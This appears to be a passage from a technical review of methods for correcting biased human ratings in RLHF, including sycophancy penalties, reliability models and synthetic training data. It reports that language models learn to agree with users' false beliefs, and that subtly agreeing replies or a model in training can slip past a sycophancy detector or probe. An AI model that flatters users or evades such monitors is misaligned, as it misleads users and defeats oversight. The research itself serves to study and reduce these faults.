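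Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's replies. Raising N made the selected replies more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. This result is partly arithmetic, because they used the same reward model to measure the preference and to select the replies. It is still informative, because a preference measured on one model's replies predicted what would happen with another's.

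They did not test the penalty but cite an earlier experiment as support. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward. They computed the score with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activity. They fitted the probe to about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers.

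Papadatos and Freedman had a chatbot comment on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. They measured sycophancy by how much the user's opinion changed the warmth of the comments, with GPT-4 judging which comment was more positive. When they picked the best of up to 32 comments with an ordinary reward model, sycophancy rose as the number of comments grew, but it fell when they subtracted the probe's score first.

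This shows that a penalty can reverse the effect of a reward model that favours sycophancy, but it is weaker support for the formula Shapira and colleagues derived. Papadatos and Freedman based the size of their penalty on how much the rewards varied between comments, not on the starting model's rate of agreement. They also only selected from comments that a fixed model had written, whereas a model in training can learn new ways to get past a probe.

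Selecting comments with a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty. This model was trained entirely on AI-written preferences, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have avoided the human bias towards sycophancy, or may have been too small to learn it. Adding the penalty reduced sycophancy further with this model too, although it had no such bias to correct.

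### Detecting agreement and knowing the truth

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to detect when a reply endorses the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe. Blunt agreement is easy to spot, but a reply can also endorse a belief by leaving things out, or by answering a loaded question without challenging its premise.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, in the brain example, half of the starting model's agreeing replies are blunt and half are subtle, and the detector catches only the blunt ones. Training at η = 5 with a penalty of 0.405 makes the subtle replies 7.6 times as likely relative to corrections as before, while the blunt ones become no more likely. The model ends up agreeing 52 per cent of the time, and nearly nine in ten of its agreeing replies are subtle ones that the detector misses. The penalty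 has prevented only about 30 per cent of the increase in sycophancy that training would have caused without it.

The developer must also know which beliefs are false. Papadatos and Freedman first trained their probe on disputed opinions and labelled all agreement as sycophantic. Such a probe would have penalised a chatbot for agreeing that the earth is round. To fix this, they added examples in which the user is sometimes right about whether a film review is positive, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

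Mistakes here have large effects. At η = 5, a penalty of 0.405 for agreeing with a true belief divides the odds of agreement by 7.6, so a chatbot that would have confirmed the belief 90 per cent of the time would confirm it only 54 per cent of the time.

One way to avoid relying on outside knowledge is to put the evidence in the prompt. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a training reward in which one part rewards replies that follow this evidence, another rewards resistance to the user's pressure, and a separate penalty discourages hedging and flattery. This approach works for questions that a passage of text can settle.

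The poems had no correct assessment to check comments against. Papadatos and Freedman's examples counted positive comments as sycophantic when the user liked the poem and neutral comments as non-sycophantic, however good the poem was. A probe that learns this will penalise praise for an excellent poem if the user likes it. For a user with a first novel, such a penalty could produce feedback that ignores the user's hopes, without making that feedback accurate.

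### Giving less weight to ratings that look biased

Horter and colleagues cover many more kinds of error, all cognitive biases that psychologists have studied in experiments. The best-known example is the Linda problem. People read about a woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

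Developers usually give all ratings the same rationality parameter β. Horter and colleagues give each rating its own, based on a bias score D between 0 and 1. An AI judge produces this score, which estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced the rater's choice. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the score at which β equals one half, and the steepness k controls how sharply β falls around it.

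In an example with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, three raters choose the biased answer to the Linda problem and one chooses the correct answer. The judge scores each biased choice 0.8 and the correct choice 0.2, which gives them β values of about 0.047 and 0.953. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal scores, the three biased ratings have a combined pull of 3 × 0.047, or about 0.14, against 0.953 for the correct one. The fitted reward model scores the correct answer about 2.6 points higher than the biased one. With β fixed at 1, it would score the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

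No fixed β can achieve this. Setting β to 0.1 for every rating only widens the biased answer's lead from 1.1 to 11, because the fitted scores must still reproduce the same three-to-one split.

In effect, the method treats a biased rating as nearly random. It never counts such a rating as evidence for the other answer, as a full rater model might if it included how the bias works. The reward model can therefore learn the correct answer only if some raters chose it. In the example, a single sound rating can outweigh up to 20 biased ones, but if every rater makes the mistake, the reward model will learn it however small β is.

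The score has to be based on the rater's choice, not on the question alone. A question like the Linda problem tempts everyone, so scoring only the question lowers β equally for raters who fell for it and raters who did not. When Horter and colleagues scored only the question on a small dataset, the trained model gave the correct answer 9.4 per cent of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. Scoring the chosen answer raised this to 54.6 per cent.

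### Results on simulated ratings

Horter and colleagues' main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had one sound answer and one that reflected a bias. They generated the ratings themselves rather than collecting them from people, usually with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. They then trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

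Before this training, Mistral-7B chose the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to about 1.8 per cent, while training with β set by the judge raised it to 67.6 per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the uncorrected model had learned to prefer wrong answers and the corrected model was moderately good at the task. The correction had no significant effect on scores in a separate test of truthfulness.

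| Biased ratings for each sound one | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 | Sound answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method's benefit depended on how accurately the judge could pick the more biased answer, which varied greatly between biases. For the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point.

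Poor judges did no further harm, which Horter and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but models trained with a fixed β were already right less than 2 per cent of the time and had almost no room to get worse. In the Linda example, a judge that swapped the two scores would increase the biased answer's lead from 1.1 to nearly 5. With real ratings, where most people may be right about a question, a confidently wrong judge could do a lot of damage.

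They also added random noise to the judge's scores and recalculated β. Even when accuracy fell to 57 per cent, the average benefit where the judge was right exceeded the average harm where it was wrong. However, they did not retrain a model in this test. The added errors were also random, whereas the judge's real errors were concentrated in particular biases and would not cancel out.

For each kind of bias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the judge's verdicts were systematically reversed, and flipped them if so. They chose a steepness k of 30 and a threshold θ of 0.40 because these values best separated sound from biased choices on further questions with known answers. These settings make the transition much more abrupt than in the Linda example. A developer could collect this small amount of labelled data, but someone would have to name each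 bias and know the right answer to some questions about it.

### Who decides that a preference is a mistake

Both methods override what some raters said they preferred. Horter and colleagues raise the objection that it is paternalistic to let an AI model decide that people did not mean what they chose. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts save people time and effort, but a language model does not face the same limits, so it need not copy the shortcuts. A biased model could also mislead users who trust its answers too readily.

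The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, since probability theory settles it and most people accept the correction once they see why. It is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy, which they also study. Someone who finishes a project because of the effort already put in may be reasoning badly, or may care about keeping a commitment. Experiments can show that past effort influences people's choices, but whether it should is partly a question about values, so an AI judge that answers it is doing more than detecting errors.

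The objection is weaker against Shapira and colleagues' penalty because the penalty applies only to false beliefs. But somebody still has to compile the list of false beliefs, and it will be hard to decide what belongs on it in politics, or in medicine where the evidence is still changing.

### Biases that nobody has listed

Horter and colleagues found some sign that the correction carries over to new material. After training on the small dataset, one model chose the sound answer to anchoring questions from the large dataset 44.3 per cent of the time, up from 37.7 per cent. But anchoring was one of the biases in the small dataset, so this does not show that the method can correct a bias the judge has never been told to look for.

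*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a bias missing from the usual lists. Raters who work for long periods under strain may come to reward a different emotional tone, such as immediate and intense validation, whether or not the reply agrees with the user's beliefs. The hypothesis is untested, but if it is right, a penalty on agreeing with the user would miss the effect. An AI judge would probably miss it too, because it sees the prompt, the replies and the choice, but not the working conditions that cause the bias, which public datasets rarely record. Checking agreement between raters would not expose the problem either if they all work under the same conditions.

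Even a well-known bias can go uncorrected if no single rating shows it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the preference data for the open model OLMo 3. In about half of the pairs, a stronger AI model wrote the preferred reply and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply. In nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected replies from those of 23 models. Training on the full dataset made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, raising the rate from 12 to 32 per cent.

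In these pairs, preferred replies agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time (log-odds of −2.1). By Shapira and colleagues' statistic, training on this data should have made the model less sycophantic. The model seems instead to have learned mainly the general difference between the stronger and the weaker AI model, and the stronger one was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training only on the pairs that compared those two models raised the sycophancy rate to 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the weaker model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made little difference.

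This is consistent with the theorem, which treats each prompt separately and assumes a reward model that can fit any pattern of ratings. In practice, what a model learns from one kind of prompt also affects its behavior on others. A developer who looked for biased ratings in this dataset would have found almost nothing to correct.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried several remedies for the same problem. Filtering the data and adjusting the reward reduced sycophancy, but the model also learned correspondingly less of what the training was meant to teach, much as it would with gentler training. It worked far better to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, then penalise the model during training for relying on that direction to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.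 This kept sycophancy near its starting level while preserving most of the gains from training, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They could find the direction only because they knew which behaviour to look for.

Another of their experiments comes closer to catching an unlisted error. An image classifier had learned to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays by detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Fel and colleagues asked a language model which of the features the classifier might be using were not evidence of the disease. They did not mention drains, but the language model identified them, along with electrode leads and text at the edge of the image. Penalising the classifier for relying on these features made it at least as accurate as training on balanced data did, measured on the kind of patient it handled worst.

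Developers could try the same with a reward model by asking a language model which features of a reply are bad reasons to prefer it. In the X-ray experiment, medical knowledge determined what counted as evidence. The language model could rely on similar knowledge for a factual question, but for comments on a first novel it would have to decide whether warmth is a good reason to prefer a reply, which is what the developer hoped to learn from the raters.

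## Combining many raters

Developers can also look for mistakes by comparing raters with one another, without having to name each bias in advance. They give several people the same comparison and use how far they agree to decide which answer to trust. The simplest method, a majority vote, is signal repair because it cleans the ratings without any account of how raters went wrong. More elaborate methods estimate how reliable each rater is, so they are very simple rater models.

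### What a vote removes

Suppose five raters judge the same two replies, and each has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better one, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 raters the figure rises to 98 per cent. These raters make only random errors, and voting removes nearly all of them.

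Now suppose raters want accuracy but most believe the myth about brains, so each has only a 30 per cent chance of picking the correction. By the same calculation, adding raters makes the result worse. A majority of five has a 16 per cent chance of being right, and a majority of 25 has about a 2 per cent chance.

A real dataset probably contains both kinds of question, and the raters' average accuracy can hide the second kind. In the last column of this table, raters are right 80 per cent of the time on four questions in five and 30 per cent of the time on the fifth, so their average accuracy is 70 per cent.

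| Raters per question | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 30% of the time | A mixture averaging 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

The raters' combined accuracy levels off at 80 per cent, because they are more likely to be right than wrong on only 80 per cent of the questions. A developer who knew only their average accuracy would expect 25 raters to reach 98 per cent.

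### Estimating each rater's reliability

A vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that distinguishes careful raters from careless ones without needing any of the right answers. They used it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since.

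The method gives each rater a table of error rates. For every possible right answer, the table lists how often that rater gives each possible answer, so it can represent someone who often calls a clear difference a tie as well as someone who guesses. The developer starts with neither the tables nor the right answers, and estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the right answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
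2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each answer. This fills in the tables.
3. Use the tables to calculate how probable each answer is for every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that t is the right answer to a question is proportional to

(how common t is overall) × (rater 1's rate of giving their answer when t is right) × (rater 2's rate) × …

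Suppose Ann is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben and Cara are each right 60 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally common. Ann picks the correction, while the other two pick the agreeing reply. The odds in favour of the correction are 0.9/0.1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, so Ann's rating outweighs the other two combined.

It may seem odd that anyone could learn Ann's accuracy without an answer key, but the agreement between raters contains it. Write x for twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two raters make independent errors, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their x values. Ann agrees with Ben 58 per cent of the time, and with Cara 58 per cent of the time, which gives 0.16 for both pairs. Ben and Cara agree 52 per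 cent of the time, which gives 0.04. Therefore

x² for Ann = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

so x is 0.8 and Ann is right 90 per cent of the time.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so the votes fit equally well if every supposed right answer is reversed and Ann is right 10 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the first solution, but doing so assumes that the majority is usually right.

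### How a shared mistake becomes the truth

Multiplying the raters' error rates in step 3 is valid only if their errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, and shared beliefs break this assumption. Five raters who believe the same myths might each be right only 30 per cent of the time. Their votes would look the same as those of five raters who were right 70 per cent of the time, if the opposite answers were true. The method therefore estimates their accuracy at 70 per cent, and when all five agree on a false answer, it gives that answer a probability of almost 99 per cent.

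The result can be just as bad when raters are usually right. Suppose four raters answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly and share a false belief about the rest, while a fifth checks everything and is always right. The four always agree, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent and the fifth rater's at 80 per cent.

Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists later versions of the method that allow for difficult questions, groups of similar raters and correlated answers. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), which pools answers from AI agents, counts agents built on the same underlying model as roughly one vote. This helps if the related agents are a minority, but its signal for detecting shared errors gets worse when those agents are the majority, as in the brain example.

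Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, worked out how far modelling the shared bias can help. They consider a label that one person has already given and that others then check. The chance that a check supports the label is

1 / (1 + exp(−(±w + d)))

Here w measures how well checkers can tell right from wrong. It is added if the label is right and subtracted if it is wrong. The shift d comes from a bias all the checkers share, such as a preference for longer replies. If d is larger than w, a wrong label passes more than half its checks, and a developer who treats the checks as independent eventually becomes certain that the label is right.

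Including the bias in the model prevents this false certainty, but it may not reveal whether the label is right. When d is exactly 2w, a wrong label that the bias favours passes as often as a right label does without the bias. Suppose the developer starts out 60 per cent sure that the label is right and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bias is active. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, the developer's confidence settles at 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78 per cent, however many more people check the label.

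At that point the developer needs a different kind of evidence. Asking someone to label the pair afresh may work if the bias affects fresh labels less than reviews of existing ones. Yang, Liwang and colleagues built a system for deciding when to switch. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it lowered the combined penalty for errors and checking by 4.65 per cent on average, compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The system needs advance information on how strongly each bias affects each kind of check. In their live test on a fact-checking dataset, AI models did the labelling and checking, so the test did not measure how well the approach handles human raters.

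### Reliability estimates on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to ratings of chatbot replies. Each rater's table covers three answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. After estimating the tables, they discarded the pairs they inferred to be ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. The weighting is gentle enough that a pair on which five equally reliable raters split three to two still counts about 58 per cent as much as a unanimous one.

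The ratings and their errors were real. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them experts. The dataset drawn from HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but does not identify the raters. The researchers treated ratings in the same list position as coming from one rater, so a single "rater" in that dataset may be many people.

They then trained small open models directly on the preferred and rejected replies, a common alternative to fitting a separate reward model. An AI judge compared each model's replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. With MultiPref ratings and the most common training method, Llama-3-8B won 35.6 per cent of comparisons without the reliability estimates and 38.3 per cent with them, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long replies. Most results improved with the estimates, though a few fell slightly. The largest gains came where ordinary training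 had gone badly. On HelpSteer2, one training method lowered Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6 to 12.3 per cent without the estimates. With them, the win rate was 25.6 per cent, still lower than before that training.

The reliability estimates appear to contribute more than the weighting. Removing the weighting alone lowered the adjusted win rate by less than a percentage point, but removing the estimates lowered it to 35.8 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary training. Simply dropping the comparisons that raters felt least sure about gave 36.1 per cent.

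Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use a related method that does not need several ratings of the same pair, because the model in training acts as the second opinion. The probability that a rating is correct is

p × q / (p × q + (1 − p)(1 − q))

where q is the rater's estimated reliability and p is the probability that the model itself gives to the reply the rater chose being better. Suppose a rater is right 90 per cent of the time, but the model gives their choice only a 5 per cent chance of being better. The rating then has a 32 per cent chance of being correct, and it pulls the model towards the rater's choice less than a third as strongly as in ordinary training. On MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B's adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent.

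The model's own faults could become the standard for judging raters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong ratings. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but those started from models that already behaved well by ordinary standards. Earlier work on three open models found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference training. A sycophantic starting model might treat a rater's preference for an honest correction as a mistake.

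Both projects show that reliability estimates can improve a model's scores from an AI judge. Neither had reference answers for the human ratings, so neither could check whether the ratings it discounted were wrong. To test whether their method recovers a rater's true reliability, Cao and colleagues added artificial noise to ratings and treated GPT-4o's choices as correct. Recovering the rate of added noise is much easier than detecting a belief that most raters share.

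### Reversing an unreliable rater

A rater who is wrong nearly every time is useful, because a developer can reverse their answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build this into the Bradley-Terry formula. They replace β with a separate trust value α for each rater, which may be negative:

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r_A − r_C)))

Training adjusts the scores and the trust values together. A rater's trust value rises if they agree with the current scores, moves towards zero if they choose at random, and becomes negative if they consistently oppose the scores, so that their choices count in reverse. This method applies one trust value to all of a person's ratings, whereas Horter and colleagues lower β for individual ratings that look biased.

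All the raters were simulated. In the simplest test, the researchers generated the raters' choices from a known reward and checked whether training recovered that reward or its opposite. Training recovered the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, who preferred the worse option. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it recovered the opposite reward every time. The researchers also tried every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten. Training succeeded about 99 per cent of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and usually failed when they did not.

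The ambiguity in Ann's accuracy explains this. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the ratings which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with all the scores at zero and all the raters equally trusted, so the majority of raters determines the direction of the first step. When they started from large random scores instead, with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, they recovered the right reward in only 36 per cent of runs.

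When most raters were reliable, the new method greatly improved results for simulated robots. In a task that involved sweeping an object into a hole, with one adversarial rater in four, the new method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. One of the three comparison methods succeeded about half as often, and the other two stayed near zero. Consistently bad raters were also more useful than random ones. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two random ones and an adversary produced a score of 533, compared with 263 when a third random rater replaced the adversary.

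It is harder to say which real raters would count as adversaries. Someone who misread the instructions and always marked the worse reply would. A rater who judges most replies well but favours flattery would not, because a single trust value covers both habits and would stay positive. Hosseini and colleagues list trust that varies with the situation as future work. They also suggest using outside evidence to determine the direction of the scores. A few questions with reference answers might be enough.

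### When the minority is not mistaken

All these methods assume that each comparison has one right answer. In the first explanation of the brain example, sixty raters value comfort, forty value accuracy, and nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the same hundred people judge many such prompts. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the sixty are always right and the forty always wrong. Someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, so the method then counts the forty votes for correction as further evidence for agreement, treating a disagreement over values as unanimous support for the majority. A negative trust value would have the same effect.

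Huang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences differ, and describe the answer they infer as a statistical summary rather than the single correct one. Their method often leaves out disputed pairs. It classified 29 per cent of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12 per cent when all raters counted equally. Leaving disputed pairs out avoids teaching the model one side's view, but the model then learns nothing from them about what either side wants.

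Researchers who study subjective labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, have tried keeping the raters separate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites two examples. Davani and colleagues found that models which preserve individual raters' perspectives can do better than models trained on majority votes. Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how its members would vote. Jury learning keeps dissenting views available and forces the developer to decide openly whose views should count. However, it doesn't separate error from disagreement, so the model will represent a juror who believes the myth about brains as faithfully as one who values comfort.

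Most reward models do not record who gave which rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, a single reward model ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others.

This can produce a result that most raters reject. Add a third reply to the brain example, so that one agrees with the user, one corrects the user gently and one corrects them bluntly. Sixty raters like the agreeing reply best and the blunt one least. The other forty like the gentle correction best and the agreeing reply least. If every rater compares every pair, the results are:

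| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 60% against gentle, 60% against blunt | 60% |
| Corrects gently | 40% against agreeing, 100% against blunt | 70% |
| Corrects bluntly | 40% against agreeing, 0% against gentle | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores the gentle correction highest, about 0.3 points above the agreeing reply. It predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose the gentle correction over the agreeing reply, but only 40 per cent do.

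The gentle correction may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But its score did not come from weighing the two groups' interests. If the developer had left the blunt reply out of the data, the agreeing reply would have had the higher score. The result depends on which alternatives are in the dataset, even when raters' opinions of the two leading replies stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. From a wide range, the developer could tell that some unrecorded difference between raters might matter, but not what the difference was.

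### Ratings that may not reflect a preference

Disagreement between raters is informative only if each of them has a view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that sometimes they don't. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

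They separate four kinds of response. A rater may have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. Or they may form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. The task may have confused them, so that the answer measures the confusion. Finally, they may have a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on which kind a developer has collected:

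- **Time.** Does the rater give the same answer to the same item on another occasion?
- **Wording.** Does the answer survive a change of phrasing that keeps the meaning?
- **Order.** Does it depend on which reply came first?
- **Related items.** Does the rater take a consistent position on questions about the same value?

They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20 per cent of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request. Across the pairs they judged equivalent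 in meaning, about 17 per cent of scores differed by more than 30 points.

Pooling the ratings did not cancel out these inconsistencies. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases.

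That does not prove the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who find everything harmful. The wording test also used only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

They consider the objection that careless raters explain the results, and reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content and also appear among people who pass attention checks. They also consider whether a richer noise model could handle the problem. They answer that the kinds of response need different treatment: a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but redesign the question if its wording created the preference. This seems right for a greeting scored 10, 50 and 100, but it is less clear for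 a first novel, where a reader's opinion may really change on a second reading.

Consistency checks also can't detect a stable mistake. A rater who believes the myth about brains will probably choose the reply that repeats it, whatever the order or wording. The checks can also miss differences in how raters interpret the task. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be consistent.

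### Working conditions that affect everyone

A mistake that all the raters share need not come from a shared belief. The hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, that strain makes raters favour more intense validation, is one example. Suppose a fraction f of the ratings come from strained raters, and that strain raises their chance of preferring the more validating reply by δ. The pooled share then moves by

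f × δ

If f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 points, the shift is 3 points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. A Bradley-Terry model would give the validating reply a lead of 0.12, and training at η = 5 would multiply its odds by about 1.8. Adding raters from the same workforce would not reduce the shift.

Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. When raters who work together tend to make the same choices, each additional person contributes less new information. With groups of n people and a correlation of ρ between members' choices, a sample is worth the number of raters divided by

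1 + (n − 1)ρ

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a vote share near 50 per cent rises from 1.6 points to 7.2, which would easily hide a 3-point shift. The shift itself would be just as large if the raters chose independently.

All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The indirect evidence comes mostly from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain, heavy workloads and poor support. We do not know how often people who compare chatbot replies work under similar conditions, or whether strain would change their choices as the hypothesis predicts.

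The paper proposes tests but reports no data from them. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing material. Models trained on their choices should be unusually validating when users describe grief or loneliness, but not when they ask for facts. A planned pilot study would look for this pattern in three training stages of the open model Tülu 3. It could show whether the proposed measurements work, but not whether raters' working conditions caused any difference, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train that model. A direct test needs records of who rated what, when, and after how much distressing material.

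## Training on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a mistake that all the raters share. Developers can instead fix a behaviour without raters, by writing training examples in which a user states an opinion that has no bearing on the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had 8 to 540 billion parameters.

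They had first found that these models could abandon a correct answer to agree with the user. All but the smallest model rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time, but when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

### How to build an example

The method has five steps:

1. Take an item with a known label from a public dataset, such as a sentence from a film review labelled as positive.
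2. Turn it into a claim that is either true or false.
3. Invent a user who agrees or disagrees with the claim, regardless of whether it is true.
4. Ask the model about the claim without the user's opinion, and discard the example if the model gets it wrong.
5. Train the model to give the correct answer to the examples that remain.

One of the examples looks like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
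|---|---|
| The user | Daniel Acevedo, 69, a Stanford professor with a PhD in linguistics from MIT |
| The claim | "This movie is great" is positive sentiment |
| The user's opinion | Disagrees |
| The answer the model learns to give | Agree |

Wei and colleagues drew their claims from 17 datasets and mixed the resulting examples with ordinary training data at a ratio of five to one. The extra training took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the model.

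The fourth step, which removes claims that the model can't judge, is important. If the invented users are right half the time, a model that copies them scores 50 per cent, while a model that relies on what it knows about the claim scores close to 100. Training therefore favours relying on knowledge. When the model can't judge a claim, neither approach helps, and the correct answers look random. The model may then learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step, one of their 62-billion-parameter models behaved erratically on the false sums. With the step included, it was almost always right.

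After training, the three larger models rejected false sums nearly every time, even when the user endorsed them. The training examples contained no arithmetic, so these models had generalised beyond what they practised. The smallest model agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it had been guessing in the fourth step too. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7 and 10.0 per cent less often than before.

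Every sum in the arithmetic test was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have passed. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but found that the models could not reliably recognise them as correct even when no user's opinion was given. They also used the same question format for training and testing, so they could not tell whether the improvement would carry over to ordinary conversation.

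### What the examples assume about users

In this training data, a linguistics professor judges claims about language no more accurately than chance. Real users are often better informed, and a model should sometimes change its answer because of what they say.

Suppose a model thinks a claim is 40 per cent likely to be true, and a user who is right about such claims 80 per cent of the time says that it is true. If the user's judgement is independent of the model's evidence, the odds that the claim is true become

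0.4/0.6 × 0.8/0.2 ≈ 2.7

or a probability of about 73 per cent. A model that had learned to ignore users would stick with "false" and be wrong in nearly three such cases out of four.

Ignoring the user doesn't reduce accuracy on the training examples, because the fourth step keeps only claims that the model judged correctly on its own. It could reduce accuracy on claims where the model is unsure and the user knows more, but the original tests did not cover those. The method therefore contains an account of human error, in which a user's opinion carries no information about the truth, but nobody fits this account to data.

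### Easy claims and hard theorems

Training of this kind works much less well when the truth is hard to find. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 problems from that year's mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. One problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version is to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. A model counts as sycophantic if it misses the flaw and produces a "proof".

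They then tried to train the fault out of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They altered about half of 15,000 other problems in the same way, had the model attempt them all, and kept about 13,000 good replies. A good reply to a false theorem had to spot the error, disprove the statement and recover the original theorem. About nine in ten of the training examples were false theorems. The rest were sound problems, included so that the model would not start rejecting everything.

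The share of false theorems that the model tried to prove fell only from 55.6 to 51.0 per cent. With 504 problems, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points if the two sets of results are independent, so part of the improvement could be due to chance.

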